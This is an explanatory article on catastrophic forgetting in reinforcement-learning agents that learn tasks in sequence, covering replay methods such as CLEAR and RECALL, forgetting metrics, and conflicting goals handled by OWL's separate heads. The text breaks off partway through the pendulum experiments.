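# Catastrophic forgetting in reinforcement-learning agents that learn tasks in sequence, and the problem of specifying tasks whose goals change

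## How reinforcement-learning agents learn, and how forgetting is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a maze game or a table with a robot arm, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Nobody shows it the correct action, so it has to discover which actions bring the most reward over time. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

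When an agent learns several tasks in a row, training on a new task can ruin its performance on an old one, sometimes within a few updates. Researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. A separate problem can arise from the task specification, which is whatever tells the agent what to do, usually just the reward function. If the environment or the designer's goal changes but the reward function doesn't, the agent can keep its skill and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to carry parcels to door 3. If it can no longer find door 3 after learning to recharge itself, it has forgotten part of the first task. But if it still goes to door 3 after the vans have moved to door 5, the problem is the specification, and preventing forgetting won't fix it.

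### States, actions, rewards and values

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple of five parts:

- a set of states S, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function p(s′ | s, a), the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s (also called the dynamics);
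- a reward function r(s, a);
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of its return, the discounted sum of the rewards to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A value function gives the expected return under a given policy. The state value V(s) is the expected return starting from state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

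The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates these with a small example. An agent moves up or down a column of five cells, and the episode ends when it reaches the top or bottom cell. The reward is 1 for entering the bottom cell and 0 for every other move. With γ = 0.9, and assuming the agent follows the best policy afterwards, moving down is worth 1 from the cell just above the goal, 0.9 from the cell above that and 0.81 from the next. Moving up from the middle cell is worth only 0.729, because the agent has to come back. The best policy is therefore to move down from every cell. With γ = 0, only the move into the bottom cell has any value. If γ were 1, moving up and moving down from the middle cell would be worth the same, because the agent could still reach the goal after moving up, and it would have no reason to prefer the shorter route.

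An agent usually doesn't know the transition function, so it has to estimate values from experience. Q-learning is a standard method for doing this. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the agent moves its estimate of Q(s, a) toward the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions available in s′. In the column, the agent could store its estimates in a table with one entry per state and action, and changing one entry would leave the others alone. For anything as large as a video game, the agent instead uses a neural network whose weights are shared by all states. An update for one state then shifts the estimates for many others, which lets the network generalize to screens it has never seen but also causes it to forget.

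### On-policy learning, off-policy learning and the replay buffer

An agent learns on-policy when its training data come from its current policy, and off-policy when they come from another policy, often an earlier version of its own. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that reached a superhuman level, learned on-policy from games against itself. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of always taking the action that looks best, while the agent sometimes takes random actions to explore.

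*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) used a replay buffer to train deep Q-networks (DQN) on seven Atari games from the screen image alone. The networks beat earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. At each step, the agent acts, stores the state, action, reward and next state in the buffer, then updates the network on a batch of 32 stored steps drawn at random. Each experience can be used in many updates, and the random draws break up the strong correlation between consecutive frames.

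Replay requires off-policy learning, because the agent chose the stored actions using older weights. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that training can diverge when off-policy learning is combined with function approximation and bootstrapping (updating estimates from other estimates), a combination called the "deadly triad".

The Atari buffer held the most recent million frames and overwrote older ones. That is enough to smooth training on one game, but it does little to prevent forgetting of a game the agent has stopped playing, because a million frames after the switch, the buffer contains nothing from the old game. Reducing forgetting by keeping old experience requires a different rule for what to store.

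### What can change between tasks

Khetarpal and colleagues define a task as one stationary Markov decision process, meaning one whose parts do not change over time. In the most general case, the transitions, rewards, observations and available actions may all vary from task to task. Pan, Yang and colleagues report in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that, in practice, researchers commonly hold the states, actions and observations fixed and let the reward function and transitions change.

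In the column, moving the reward from the bottom cell to the top one reverses the best action in every cell but leaves the dynamics the same. Making the floor slippery, so that "down" sometimes carries the agent up, changes the dynamics and the values but not the reward function. Adding ten cells gives the agent new states to learn about.

When the reward moves, the agent may also be unable to tell which task it faces, because it observes the same thing in the middle cell under both reward functions. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, therefore give the learner a task descriptor with each input. The descriptor can be a number or, in principle, a paragraph of instructions. Without one, the agent has to infer the task from what happens to it. Khetarpal and colleagues describe a second view of tasks that fits this case, in which the task is a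 hidden part of the state and the agent must form beliefs about it. Pan and colleagues list the setting without task labels as a separate scenario, in which the agent may not know when one task ends and the next begins.

### Forgetting with two weights

Forgetting can occur in a model with only two weights. One such model predicts w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input x = (x₁, x₂). Its weights start at (0, 0) and are trained by gradient descent on the squared error. Each update moves the weights along the direction of the input, by an amount proportional to the error.

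Task A consists of one example, the input (1, 1) with target 2. Training raises both weights together until they reach (1, 1), where the output is correct. Task B also has one example, the input (1, 0) with target 0. The predictor outputs 1, which is too high. Since the second input is 0, only the first weight contributed to that error, so training lowers the first weight to 0 and leaves the second at 1.

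| Stage | Weights | Answer on A (target 2) | Answer on B (target 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| After training on B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| After training on both together | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

The answer on A has fallen from 2 to 1 because of the order of training. The predictor has the capacity for both tasks, since the weights (0, 2) fit both. Training on both examples together, with a step size of one half (on half the squared error), moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 1), then (0.5, 1), (0.5, 1.25), (0.375, 1.375) and on toward (0, 2). Whenever B's example pulls the first weight down, an error appears on A, and correcting it pushes the second weight up. In the sequential run, A's example is absent while the predictor trains on B, so this error is never corrected.

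A different B could have made the tasks truly incompatible. If B had asked for the answer 0 on A's own input, (1, 1), no weights would fit both, whether the training came in sequence or all at once. That is interference without any forgetting, and only a task label or some other extra input would resolve it. (The older literature uses "catastrophic interference" as a synonym for catastrophic forgetting, which blurs this.)

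Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test for conflict between sequential tasks by keeping some examples of the old task and taking the inner product of two loss gradients, one computed on those examples and one on the new example. If it is negative, a small step for the new task will raise the loss on the old one. Partway through B, at weights (0.5, 1), the gradient is (0.5, 0) for B and (−0.5, −0.5) for A, so the inner product is −0.25 and the tasks conflict. The test detects no conflict at (1, 1), where B's training begins, because the error on A is zero there and so is its gradient, but it does detect one after the first step. When the tasks conflict, their method replaces the proposed step with the nearest one that does not conflict. At (0.5, 1), the replacement lowers the first weight and raises the second by the same amount, which keeps the answer on A from falling any further.

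This happens because the two inputs overlap. If task B's input had been (1, −1), training on it would have kept w₁ + w₂ at 2, and the answer for task A would not have changed.

### Early experiments and the stability–plasticity dilemma

Psychologists who used neural networks as models of human memory encountered catastrophic forgetting at the end of the 1980s. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, credits two papers with bringing it to wider attention. In the earlier one, from 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it answered them all correctly, and then on the 17 that involve a two. Its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five trials on the twos, to 1% by the tenth trial, and to zero by the fifteenth. People forget more gradually under such conditions, as in an older experiment by Barnes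 and Underwood, where subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with one set of adjectives and then with another.

The other paper was Ratcliff (1990), *Connectionist models of recognition memory*. Ratcliff gave networks standard memory tests in which they studied items one after another. Again, the networks quickly forgot well-learned material as they studied new material. They also did not get steadily better at telling studied items from new ones, and in some cases got worse.

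French traces catastrophic forgetting to the single set of shared weights, which also lets a network generalize. Many of the early remedies reduced the overlap between the network's internal representations, for instance by keeping only a few units active for each input. They worked up to a point, but the networks then generalized less well. In the same period, McRae and Hetherington showed that in a domain with a lot of regular structure, a network that had first trained on a random sample of the domain no longer suffered catastrophic forgetting in later learning, because new examples resembled what it had already learned and so disrupted little of it.

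The order of training also seems to matter for some animals. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They adjusted back to 40 seconds no faster than they had adjusted to 8, as if they had completely forgotten the original learning. Rats that had learned both durations together could later switch between them quickly.

The stability–plasticity dilemma underlies all these cases. A learner needs stability, the ability to keep old skills, and plasticity, the ability to learn new ones, but a change that helps one tends to hurt the other. A lookup table, for example, is perfectly stable but cannot generalize. Pan and colleagues add a third requirement, scalability, because an agent with unlimited resources could avoid the dilemma by storing all its data and training a separate model for every task. It is also unclear how stable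 an agent should be. Khetarpal and colleagues compare the agent to someone who played tennis when young and has not practiced since. If that person now plays badly, we would not normally call it a failure of learning.

### Why reinforcement learning adds a difficulty

A reinforcement-learning agent can face much the same problem as in the two-weight example even if nobody switches the task, because its policy determines the data it trains on. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, most of the training samples come from the left-hand side of the screen while moving left looks best. If the agent's estimates shift and moving right looks better, the samples shift to the right-hand side. The training data have changed, even though the game and its scoring have not. Mnih and colleagues warn that such feedback loops can trap the agent in a poor policy or make the learning diverge.

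Similarly, an agent in the column of cells can forget part of a task while still practicing it. If it starts in the middle and always moves down, it never visits the cell above, so it gathers no new evidence about that cell. But if it uses a network, updates for the other cells keep changing its estimate for that one.

The targets also change during training, unlike the fixed answers in supervised learning, because the Q-learning target includes the network's own current estimates. Replay reduces both effects by averaging over the behavior of many past policies, but only those whose experience is still in the buffer.

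An agent can also do badly on an old task for a reason other than forgetting. In *loss of plasticity*, the network becomes less able to learn anything, old or new. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had Rainbow, a highly tuned descendant of DQN, cycle through Atari games for 20 million frames at a time without ever resetting its weights. An agent that merely forgot each game would start from scratch on every return and climb back to its earlier score. Rainbow learned more slowly on each return and usually finished lower, and on some games it eventually stopped improving at all. Its weights changed less and less even though its errors stayed large. The authors suspect that forgetting and loss of plasticity were both at work. (They did not actually train the forgetful agent they compared it with; they reused Rainbow's scores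 from its first visit to each game, which seems a fair stand-in.)

### Backward transfer

To put a number on forgetting, one has to test the agent on every task after each stage of training. Let R(i, j) be its performance on task j after training on task i. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define backward transfer for a sequence of T tasks as

BWT = [1 / (T − 1)] × Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], summed over i = 1, …, T − 1.

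This measure is the final performance on each task except the last, minus the performance right after the agent learned that task, averaged over those tasks. Negative values mean forgetting, and positive values mean that later training improved the earlier skills. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used classification accuracy. For reinforcement learning, Pan and colleagues use success rate or total reward, scaled to between 0 and 1 so that tasks with different scoring can be averaged together.

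Suppose an agent learns three tasks and has these success rates:

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Task 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Task 3 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Performance on task 1 fell from 0.90 to 0.50, a change of −0.40, and performance on task 2 rose from 0.80 to 0.85, a change of +0.05. Backward transfer is therefore (−0.40 + 0.05) / 2 = −0.175.

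Backward transfer averages losses with gains, so the small gain on task 2 partly offsets task 1's loss of almost half its success rate. Pan and colleagues describe a forgetting score that counts only losses. Here it is 0.40 for task 1 and 0 for the other two, or about 0.13 on average. Neither score uses the 0.60 in the middle row, which shows that most of the damage to task 1 came from training on task 2. An agent that never learned anything would have a backward transfer of zero, so the final average performance (0.68 here) should be reported with it. Loss of plasticity would appear as low diagonal entries for later tasks, because the agent never learns them well.

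A low score on an old task also doesn't show how much the agent has lost. French describes a "savings" measure, due to Hetherington and Seidenberg, which records how long a network takes to relearn the old material. Some networks that fail every test item recover after brief retraining, so some apparent forgetting is shallow. Later work found cases where the loss was deeper.

All of these measures score performance on task 1 with that task's own reward function. If that function no longer matches what people want, a backward transfer of zero means only that the agent still does well by an outdated standard.

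### KL divergence

Performance can stay level while behavior changes, for example when an agent switches between two equally good routes. To measure how far the policy itself has moved, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions p and q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)], summed over all actions a.

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping p and q changes the result. Say that at some junction the old policy goes left or right with equal probability, p = (0.5, 0.5), and the new policy prefers left, q = (0.9, 0.1). Then

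KL(p‖q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

KL(q‖p) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The two values differ because their sums use different weights. KL(p‖q) weights each action by how often the old policy chooses it, so right turns get half the weight even though the new policy rarely makes them. KL(q‖p) uses the new policy's probabilities instead, so right turns get little weight. If the new policy never turns right, KL(p‖q) is infinite, while KL(q‖p) is ln 2, or about 0.69.

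A policy has one such distribution for every state, so the KL divergence between two policies is averaged over a set of states, and the choice of set can matter as much as the direction. If the policy changed at only one of the new task's ten junctions, and the agent meets all ten equally often, KL(p‖q) averages about 0.05 over those junctions. If the policy also changed in the same way at every junction of an old task, KL(p‖q) for the same two policies averages 0.51 over the old task's junctions.

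## Replaying old experience: maze tasks learned in turn

DQN's buffer kept only recent frames, so it could not stop the agent from forgetting games it no longer played. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLEAR (Continual Learning with Experience And Replay), which instead stores a random sample of everything the agent has experienced and mixes it into later training. CLEAR removed most of the forgetting on three maze tasks and needs no task labels.

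### Forgetting without interference

Before testing CLEAR, Rolnick and colleagues checked whether their three tasks interfered with each other. The tasks came from DMLab, a set of 3D environments that the agent sees in first person. In one task the agent finds objects in a maze, in another it collects objects in rooms, and in the third it opens doors with keys. They first trained a separate network on each task, then one network on all three at once, and finally one network on a single task at a time, cycling through the three repeatedly. The total amount of experience on each task was the same in all three setups.

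The network that learned the three tasks together scored 32.35, 8.81 and 20.56 on them, slightly higher than the separate networks' 29.24, 8.79 and 19.91. If the tasks interfered with each other, it should have scored lower. The paper assumes that the tasks share some image processing and basic skills, such as moving around. The network that trained on the tasks in sequence scored only 17.99, 5.01 and 10.87, and its performance on a task dropped as soon as training moved to another one. Since one network could learn all three tasks together, training in sequence must have caused the loss, as in the two-weight example.

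These scores are averages over the whole run, including the early stages and the periods when the agent was training on other tasks, so both slow learning and forgetting lower them.

Other tasks could well interfere with each other. The paper's example is learning to drive on the right side of the road while also learning to drive on the left, a kind of conflict that replay can't resolve.

### One round of training

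CLEAR is an actor-critic method, which means that its network outputs both a policy (the actor) and an estimate of the state value V (the critic). Many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner, which updates the weights. A round of training goes like this:

1. A copy plays a short stretch of the current task and stores it in the buffer. For each step it records the observation, the action, the reward, the probabilities that the policy gave to every action, and the value estimate.
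2. It draws another stretch at random from the buffer and sends both to the learner.
3. The learner assembles a batch, half of it new and half of it stored.
4. It trains the policy and the value estimates on the whole batch, using a correction called V-Trace for data that came from an older policy.
5. On the stored half only, it adds two "cloning" losses, which penalize the network for moving away from the probabilities and values recorded in step 1.

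The new half is on-policy, apart from a short delay before the copies receive the latest weights. The stored half is off-policy, sometimes by hundreds of millions of frames.

### V-Trace

At the junction in the KL example, the old policy turned left half the time and the present one turns left 90% of the time, so the stored data contain far more right turns than the present policy would make. The usual correction is to weight each stored step by the ratio π(a|s)/μ(a|s), where π is the present policy and μ is the one that chose the action. A stored right turn gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and a stored left turn gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

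Over a long stretch these ratios multiply, and their product can become so large that the estimates are very noisy. V-Trace, which *IMPALA* (2018) introduced, limits the noise by capping each ratio. The cap that worked best in that paper was 1. For a single step, the critic's target is then

v = V(s) + ρ [r + γV(s′) − V(s)], with ρ = min(1, π(a|s)/μ(a|s)).

Say the critic values the junction at 0.5, and a turn ends the episode with a reward of 1. A stored left turn has ρ = 1, so the target is 1. A stored right turn has ρ = 0.2, so the target moves only from 0.5 to 0.6. For a stretch of n steps, V-Trace adds up the corrections from all of them:

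v₀ = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ (c₀c₁…cₜ₋₁) ρₜ [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)], summed over t = 0, …, n − 1.

Each c is also a capped ratio, so one action that the current policy would rarely take shrinks the influence of everything after it.

The cap on ρ biases the critic. With a cap of 1, the critic learns the values of a policy that chooses each action in proportion to the smaller of its probabilities under π and μ. At the junction, the smaller probabilities are 0.5 for left and 0.1 for right, so the critic evaluates a policy that turns left 83% of the time, between the old policy's 50% and the present policy's 90%. When the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and the target is the ordinary on-policy target, so CLEAR can apply the same rule to both halves of the batch.

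*IMPALA* used V-Trace mainly to correct for the short delay between the copies and the learner, but it also reported a test in which half of each batch came from a replay buffer. Each agent learned one of five DMLab tasks. Adding replay raised the average score on all five tasks with V-Trace and lowered it on all five without correction. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (2019) later reported that V-Trace needs some on-policy data mixed in with the replayed data. In CLEAR, the new half of the data provides this.

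### The cloning losses

V-Trace changes how much the learner makes of an old step, but it doesn't stop the policy from drifting on old tasks. The cloning losses do that more directly. For each stored state they are

- policy cloning: KL(μ‖π), the divergence of the present policy from the stored one;
- value cloning: [V(s) − V_old(s)]², the squared change in the value estimate.

Rolnick and colleagues give both losses small weights in training, 0.01 and 0.005, compared with 1 for the loss that improves the policy and 0.5 for the one that improves the values.

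The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters when the present policy is about to abandon an action. At the junction, the two orders give:

| Present policy turns right | KL(old‖present) | KL(present‖old) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of the time | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 2.76 | 0.69 |

Rolnick and colleagues chose KL(old‖present), which keeps growing as the probability of a right turn approaches zero, so that the present policy keeps some probability on every action the old one used. A typical policy network never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so in practice this is a steep penalty on getting close. The penalty should also keep the stored data useful. If the present policy almost never turned right, V-Trace would give stored right turns a weight near zero, and the agent would learn almost nothing from them. Rolnick and colleagues make a related argument,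 that staying near the old policy makes the V-Trace estimates less noisy, but they describe it as an intuition that needs more study.

The network clones the policies it had when it stored the data, including the poor early ones. The authors expect this to matter less over time, since later and better policies make up a growing share of the buffer.

### Results on the three tasks

| Training | Objects in a maze | Collecting in rooms | Keys and doors |
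| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate networks | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| All tasks together | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| In sequence, no protection | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| CLEAR, half stored | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR, a quarter stored | 30.28 | 7.83 | 17.86 |
| CLEAR, all stored | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

CLEAR beat the separate networks on the maze task and came within about 9% of them on the other two. Its performance barely dropped when the task switched, and when a task returned, the agent resumed at its earlier level. The authors conclude that CLEAR virtually eliminates forgetting. That seems roughly right for these tasks, though we can't tell from the averages how much of the remaining gap comes from forgetting and how much from slower learning.

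Most of the improvement came from replay itself. Without the cloning losses, CLEAR kept 79% to 93% of its gain over unprotected training, depending on the task. Cloning helped most on the maze and keys-and-doors tasks.

The share of stored data made little difference within a wide range, and a share of one quarter was enough to prevent most of the forgetting. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports something similar for a language model, where replay shares from 5% to 50% worked about equally well. When the agent trained only on stored data, it kept its old skills very well and even improved at tasks it wasn't playing, since it was still learning from their stored rewards. But it learned the keys-and-doors task slowly, and its average there fell to 13.39.

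A further experiment shows why CLEAR needs new experience in each batch. Rolnick and colleagues inserted a fourth DMLab task, the "probe", at different points in the cycle of three. An agent that trained only on stored data did worse on the probe the later it appeared. Experience from a late probe is a small part of a buffer already full of other tasks. If ten tasks have each had an equal turn, the tenth makes up only a tenth of a random sample, and less than that while the agent is still learning it. CLEAR did equally well wherever the probe came, because half of every batch came from the current task.

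### Reservoir sampling and small buffers

The main runs used a buffer that could hold half of all training frames. One experiment tested whether the buffer needed to be that large by comparing capacities of 450 million, 50 million and 5 million frames in a run of 900 million.

CLEAR uses reservoir sampling to decide what to keep when its buffer is full. It gives each new stretch of experience a random number between 0 and 1, and keeps those with the highest numbers. Because the numbers don't depend on age, a full buffer of N stretches contains any given one of the t seen so far with probability N/t.

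At the end of the run, the smallest buffer therefore held about one in every 180 frames, spread evenly over the agent's history. With equal time on each of the three tasks, the buffer would hold around 1.7 million frames per task.

The scores hardly changed. The 50-million buffer averaged 30.82, 7.99 and 18.21, and the 5-million buffer 30.33, 8.00 and 18.07. The smallest buffer showed some forgetting between turns, which an average over the whole run tends to hide. The authors suggest that the network was overfitting to the few examples it had. Three tasks are a mild test of reservoir sampling, because it splits a fixed buffer among more tasks as they arrive. With a hundred equal tasks, a buffer of 5 million frames would hold 50,000 from each.

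### The Atari comparison

Rolnick and colleagues also compared CLEAR with two methods that protect the network's weights instead of storing experience. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) slows down changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Progress and Compress (P&C) learns each new task and then uses EWC to consolidate it into the network. Both have to know when one task ends and the next begins. The agents played six Atari games in a repeating cycle, and CLEAR used a quarter stored data. These are again averages over the whole run:

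| Method | Space Invaders | Krull | Beam Rider | Hero | Star Gunner | Ms. Pac-Man |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 346 | 5,512 | 953 | 2,737 | 1,065 | 754 |
| CLEAR | 427 | 8,845 | 585 | 8,106 | 992 | 1,223 |
| EWC | 549 | 5,353 | 433 | 4,499 | 704 | 640 |
| P&C | 455 | 7,025 | 743 | 3,433 | 1,262 | 925 |

CLEAR beat EWC on five of the six games. CLEAR and P&C each won three, so the paper's claim of slightly better performance depends on the size of CLEAR's wins, especially on Hero. The better argument for CLEAR is that it performed this well with a simpler method and no information about task boundaries.

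The unprotected agent beat CLEAR on Beam Rider and Star Gunner. It forgot a great deal, but it relearned each game quickly when the game came round again, which raised its average over the run. A weakness of the cyclic design is that the agent always practices its old tasks again, so these tests show little about a task that it learns once and never sees again in training.

In *CORA*, Powers, Xing and colleagues (2021) later reimplemented CLEAR and repeated the Atari test with two cycles of games instead of five. Their buffer held 25 million frames, about 4% of the run, compared with 750 million in the original. Their version still matched or beat the original results on almost every game, perhaps because they used a newer version of the underlying software. On their forgetting score, where higher is worse, the unprotected agent got 5.6, P&C 4.4, CLEAR 1.1 and EWC 0.7. EWC's score is misleadingly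 low because it failed to learn the later games and so had less to forget.

CLEAR did less well on the harder tests that Powers and colleagues added. On six games from Procgen, which generates new levels at random, it forgot less than any other method but never learned Bigfish, which the other methods did learn. On two more games, it did much worse on new levels than on the ones it had trained on. On a sequence of fifteen navigation tasks in MiniHack, it learned and retained the first five but struggled to learn later ones. The DMLab probe had shown no such loss of plasticity, but that probe came after only three other tasks.

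### Different reward scales and old data

Replay can also fail when rewards differ greatly between tasks. In *Replay-enhanced Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out that Rolnick and colleagues had tested CLEAR only on tasks with comparable reward scales. Zhang and colleagues tried plain replay on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as hammering a nail and closing a window. For each of the 100 possible pairings, the agent learned two tasks in a row and kept every step of the first in memory.

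It retained the earlier task well, with an average success rate of 0.87 and average forgetting of 0.02. But its success rate on the new task averaged 0.44 and was zero in 31 of the 100 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues blame the critic, whose errors on the old task can outweigh its errors on the new one. An agent expects large rewards on a task it has mastered but sees small ones on a task it has just started. If the values on the old task are near 1,000, an error of 1% contributes 100 to the squared error. If the values on the new task are near 1, an error of 100% contributes only 1. Training therefore mostly reduces the error on the old task. In one pair of tasks where the agent had learned nothing of the new task, giving each task its own critic raised success on the new task from 0 to 0.93, while giving each its own actor made no difference.

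As a remedy, their RECALL method rescales the critic's targets separately for each task, using a running estimate of the targets' mean and spread. Unlike CLEAR, this requires knowing which task each stored step came from.

The other problem they found is that stored data go stale. As the policy changes, it starts to choose actions that the old data don't contain. The critic may overestimate the value of these actions, and the agent can't return to the old environment to try them. In 13 of the 100 pairs, success on the earlier task fell by more than 0.1 despite the complete memory. To isolate the cause, they reran those 13 and let the agent collect fresh experience from the old environment while it learned the new task, which continual learning doesn't allow. Forgetting fell to 0.02 or less in every pair, and in the worst pair, final success on the earlier task rose from 0.58 to 0.90. Some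 pairs would probably have improved on any rerun, because they were picked for their high forgetting. But final success rose in all 13, often by a lot, so staleness seems to be the main cause.

To counter this, RECALL adds a policy-cloning loss on the stored states. The loss uses KL(present‖old), the reverse of CLEAR's order, and neither paper compares the two orders. With both changes, average success across the 100 pairs was 0.91 on the earlier task and 0.85 on the new one. In a sequence of all ten tasks, RECALL averaged 0.89, compared with 0.26 for plain replay.

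Weighting the cloning loss too heavily can hurt performance. On one sequence, setting the weight to ten times its best value lowered average success from 0.95 to 0.88 and slowed the learning of new tasks, without further reducing forgetting.

The plain replay in these experiments used a different learning algorithm from CLEAR's, with neither V-Trace nor cloning, so the results don't show that CLEAR would have failed on the robot tasks. But they do suggest that cloning helps more than the DMLab scores indicate. Zhang and colleagues also ran ClonEx, an earlier method that clones the old policy from 10,000 stored steps per task and doesn't use the old rewards. It averaged 0.85 on the ten-task sequence, close to RECALL, which stored a hundred times as much. A plausible reason for its score is that action probabilities have the same scale on every task, whatever the rewards.

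### Later use, and a test still missing

Later work has reused parts of CLEAR, but the claim that it solves forgetting has weaker support. *Dynamic Dialogue Policy for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adapted CLEAR to agents that hold conversations, and *NeuroSynth* (2026), like CLEAR, combines reservoir sampling with a KL loss on replayed states. Most of the evidence still comes from simulation. *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform* (2026) notes CLEAR's good results on the CORA tests but adds that researchers have tried few ideas of this kind on physical systems.

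In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) call the DMLab results "unusually direct evidence" that one agent can keep old skills and still learn new ones. Their main reservations are that the experiments cover a small family of tasks and never test whether the agent can revise behavior that has become wrong.

CLEAR may adapt slowly when a task's goal changes, because its buffer stores each reward as the agent received it and its cloning losses pull the policy toward past behavior. If the warehouse robot's vans moved from door 3 to door 5, the stored half of every batch would keep rewarding deliveries to door 3 until newer experience diluted it. This would happen slowly because reservoir sampling never favors recent data. After a year of deliveries to door 3, it would take another year of deliveries to door 5 before the two had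 equal shares of the buffer. Rolnick and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They write that if the available actions changed during training, keeping the old policy could do harm, and that agents may need algorithms that selectively forget some skills while protecting others.

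## Two goals in the same environment

Replay preserves old skills when one network can learn all the tasks, but not when two tasks look the same to the agent and require opposite actions. Suppose a corridor has five cells, the agent starts in the middle one, and an episode ends when it reaches either end. Task A gives a reward of 1 at the left end and nothing at the right end, and task B does the opposite. The agent observes only its position.

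If the agent's policy reaches the left end in 70% of episodes, it succeeds at A 70% of the time and at B at most 30% of the time. The two success rates can't add up to more than 100%, regardless of the network's size or the order in which it learns the tasks. This is interference, as when the two-weight model had to give two answers to the same input.

If the agent replays A while learning B, it learns values that are correct as averages over the two tasks but wrong for each. With equal amounts of experience from both, Q-learning gives the step into the left end a value of about 0.5, because that step earned a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The step into the right end also gets about 0.5. From the middle cell, with γ = 0.9, both directions are then worth 0.45, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. CLEAR's cloning losses wouldn't help, because they would push the policy left in the same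 cells where B requires going right.

The agent lacks a task label. Adding one to the observation lets the agent distinguish the middle cell in task A from the middle cell in task B. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) uses this approach for a set of tasks with the same states and dynamics. The agent sees each task's goal item, so a single policy can work for all of them.

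Without a label, the agent has to look for evidence of which task it is in. If the corridor episode continued until the agent found the reward, an agent with a memory could try the left end first and turn around if it got nothing. It would need two moves on A and six on B, whereas an agent that knew the task would need two on each. It needs the memory because it can't tell from its position alone whether it has already tried the left end.

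### OWL: a separate head for each goal

*Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) is about conflicts of this kind. Its first example is an image classification problem in which each image contains two handwritten digits. One task is to identify the upper digit, and the other is to identify the lower one. Networks with a single output layer forgot almost all of the first task after learning the second, even with EWC or Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient method. Giving each task its own output layer solved the problem.

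The paper's method for reinforcement learning, OWL, uses the same idea. Its network has shared layers that process the observation, followed by a separate linear output layer, or head, for each task. Training on a task goes like this:

1. OWL selects the head for the current task.
2. It trains the shared layers and that head with an off-policy algorithm. This is DQN when the actions are discrete and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) when they are continuous.
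3. At the end of the task, it uses EWC to protect the shared layers.
4. It empties the replay buffer, so that rewards for one goal never train the head for another.

In the corridor, head A would learn to go left and head B to go right.

At test time, nobody tells OWL which task it faces. It treats the choice of head as a multi-armed bandit problem, a repeated choice among options whose payoffs are unknown at first:

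1. All heads start with the same probability.
2. At each step, OWL draws a head at random according to these probabilities and takes the action that the head recommends.
3. It measures the head's prediction error, the difference between the value that the head predicted and its Q-learning target.
4. It adds ηf/p to the head's score, where f is larger for smaller errors, p is the head's current probability and η is a step size. The new probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores.

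OWL therefore chooses a head more often if that head predicts well. Dividing by p gives rarely chosen heads a larger boost to make up for their fewer chances.

This works only if the wrong head's errors appear early enough. Suppose task B applies in the corridor and OWL draws head A in the middle cell. Head A values a step to the left at 0.9. The step brings no reward, but head A values the next step at 1, so the target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the error is zero. The error appears only when the agent enters the left end and gets no reward, and by then the episode is over. Kessler and colleagues' test environments provide evidence earlier in the episode.

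### Results on pendulums and mazes

The pendulum experiment most resembles the corridor, because only the reward differs between its two tasks. The standard task is to hold a pendulum upright, at 0°. Kessler and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for holding it at +90° in one task and at −90° in the other. They trained the agent on each task three times, switching every 20,000 steps. The main baseline was an agent with a single head and a shared replay buffer, modeled on CLEAR but using the same learning algorithms as OWL.

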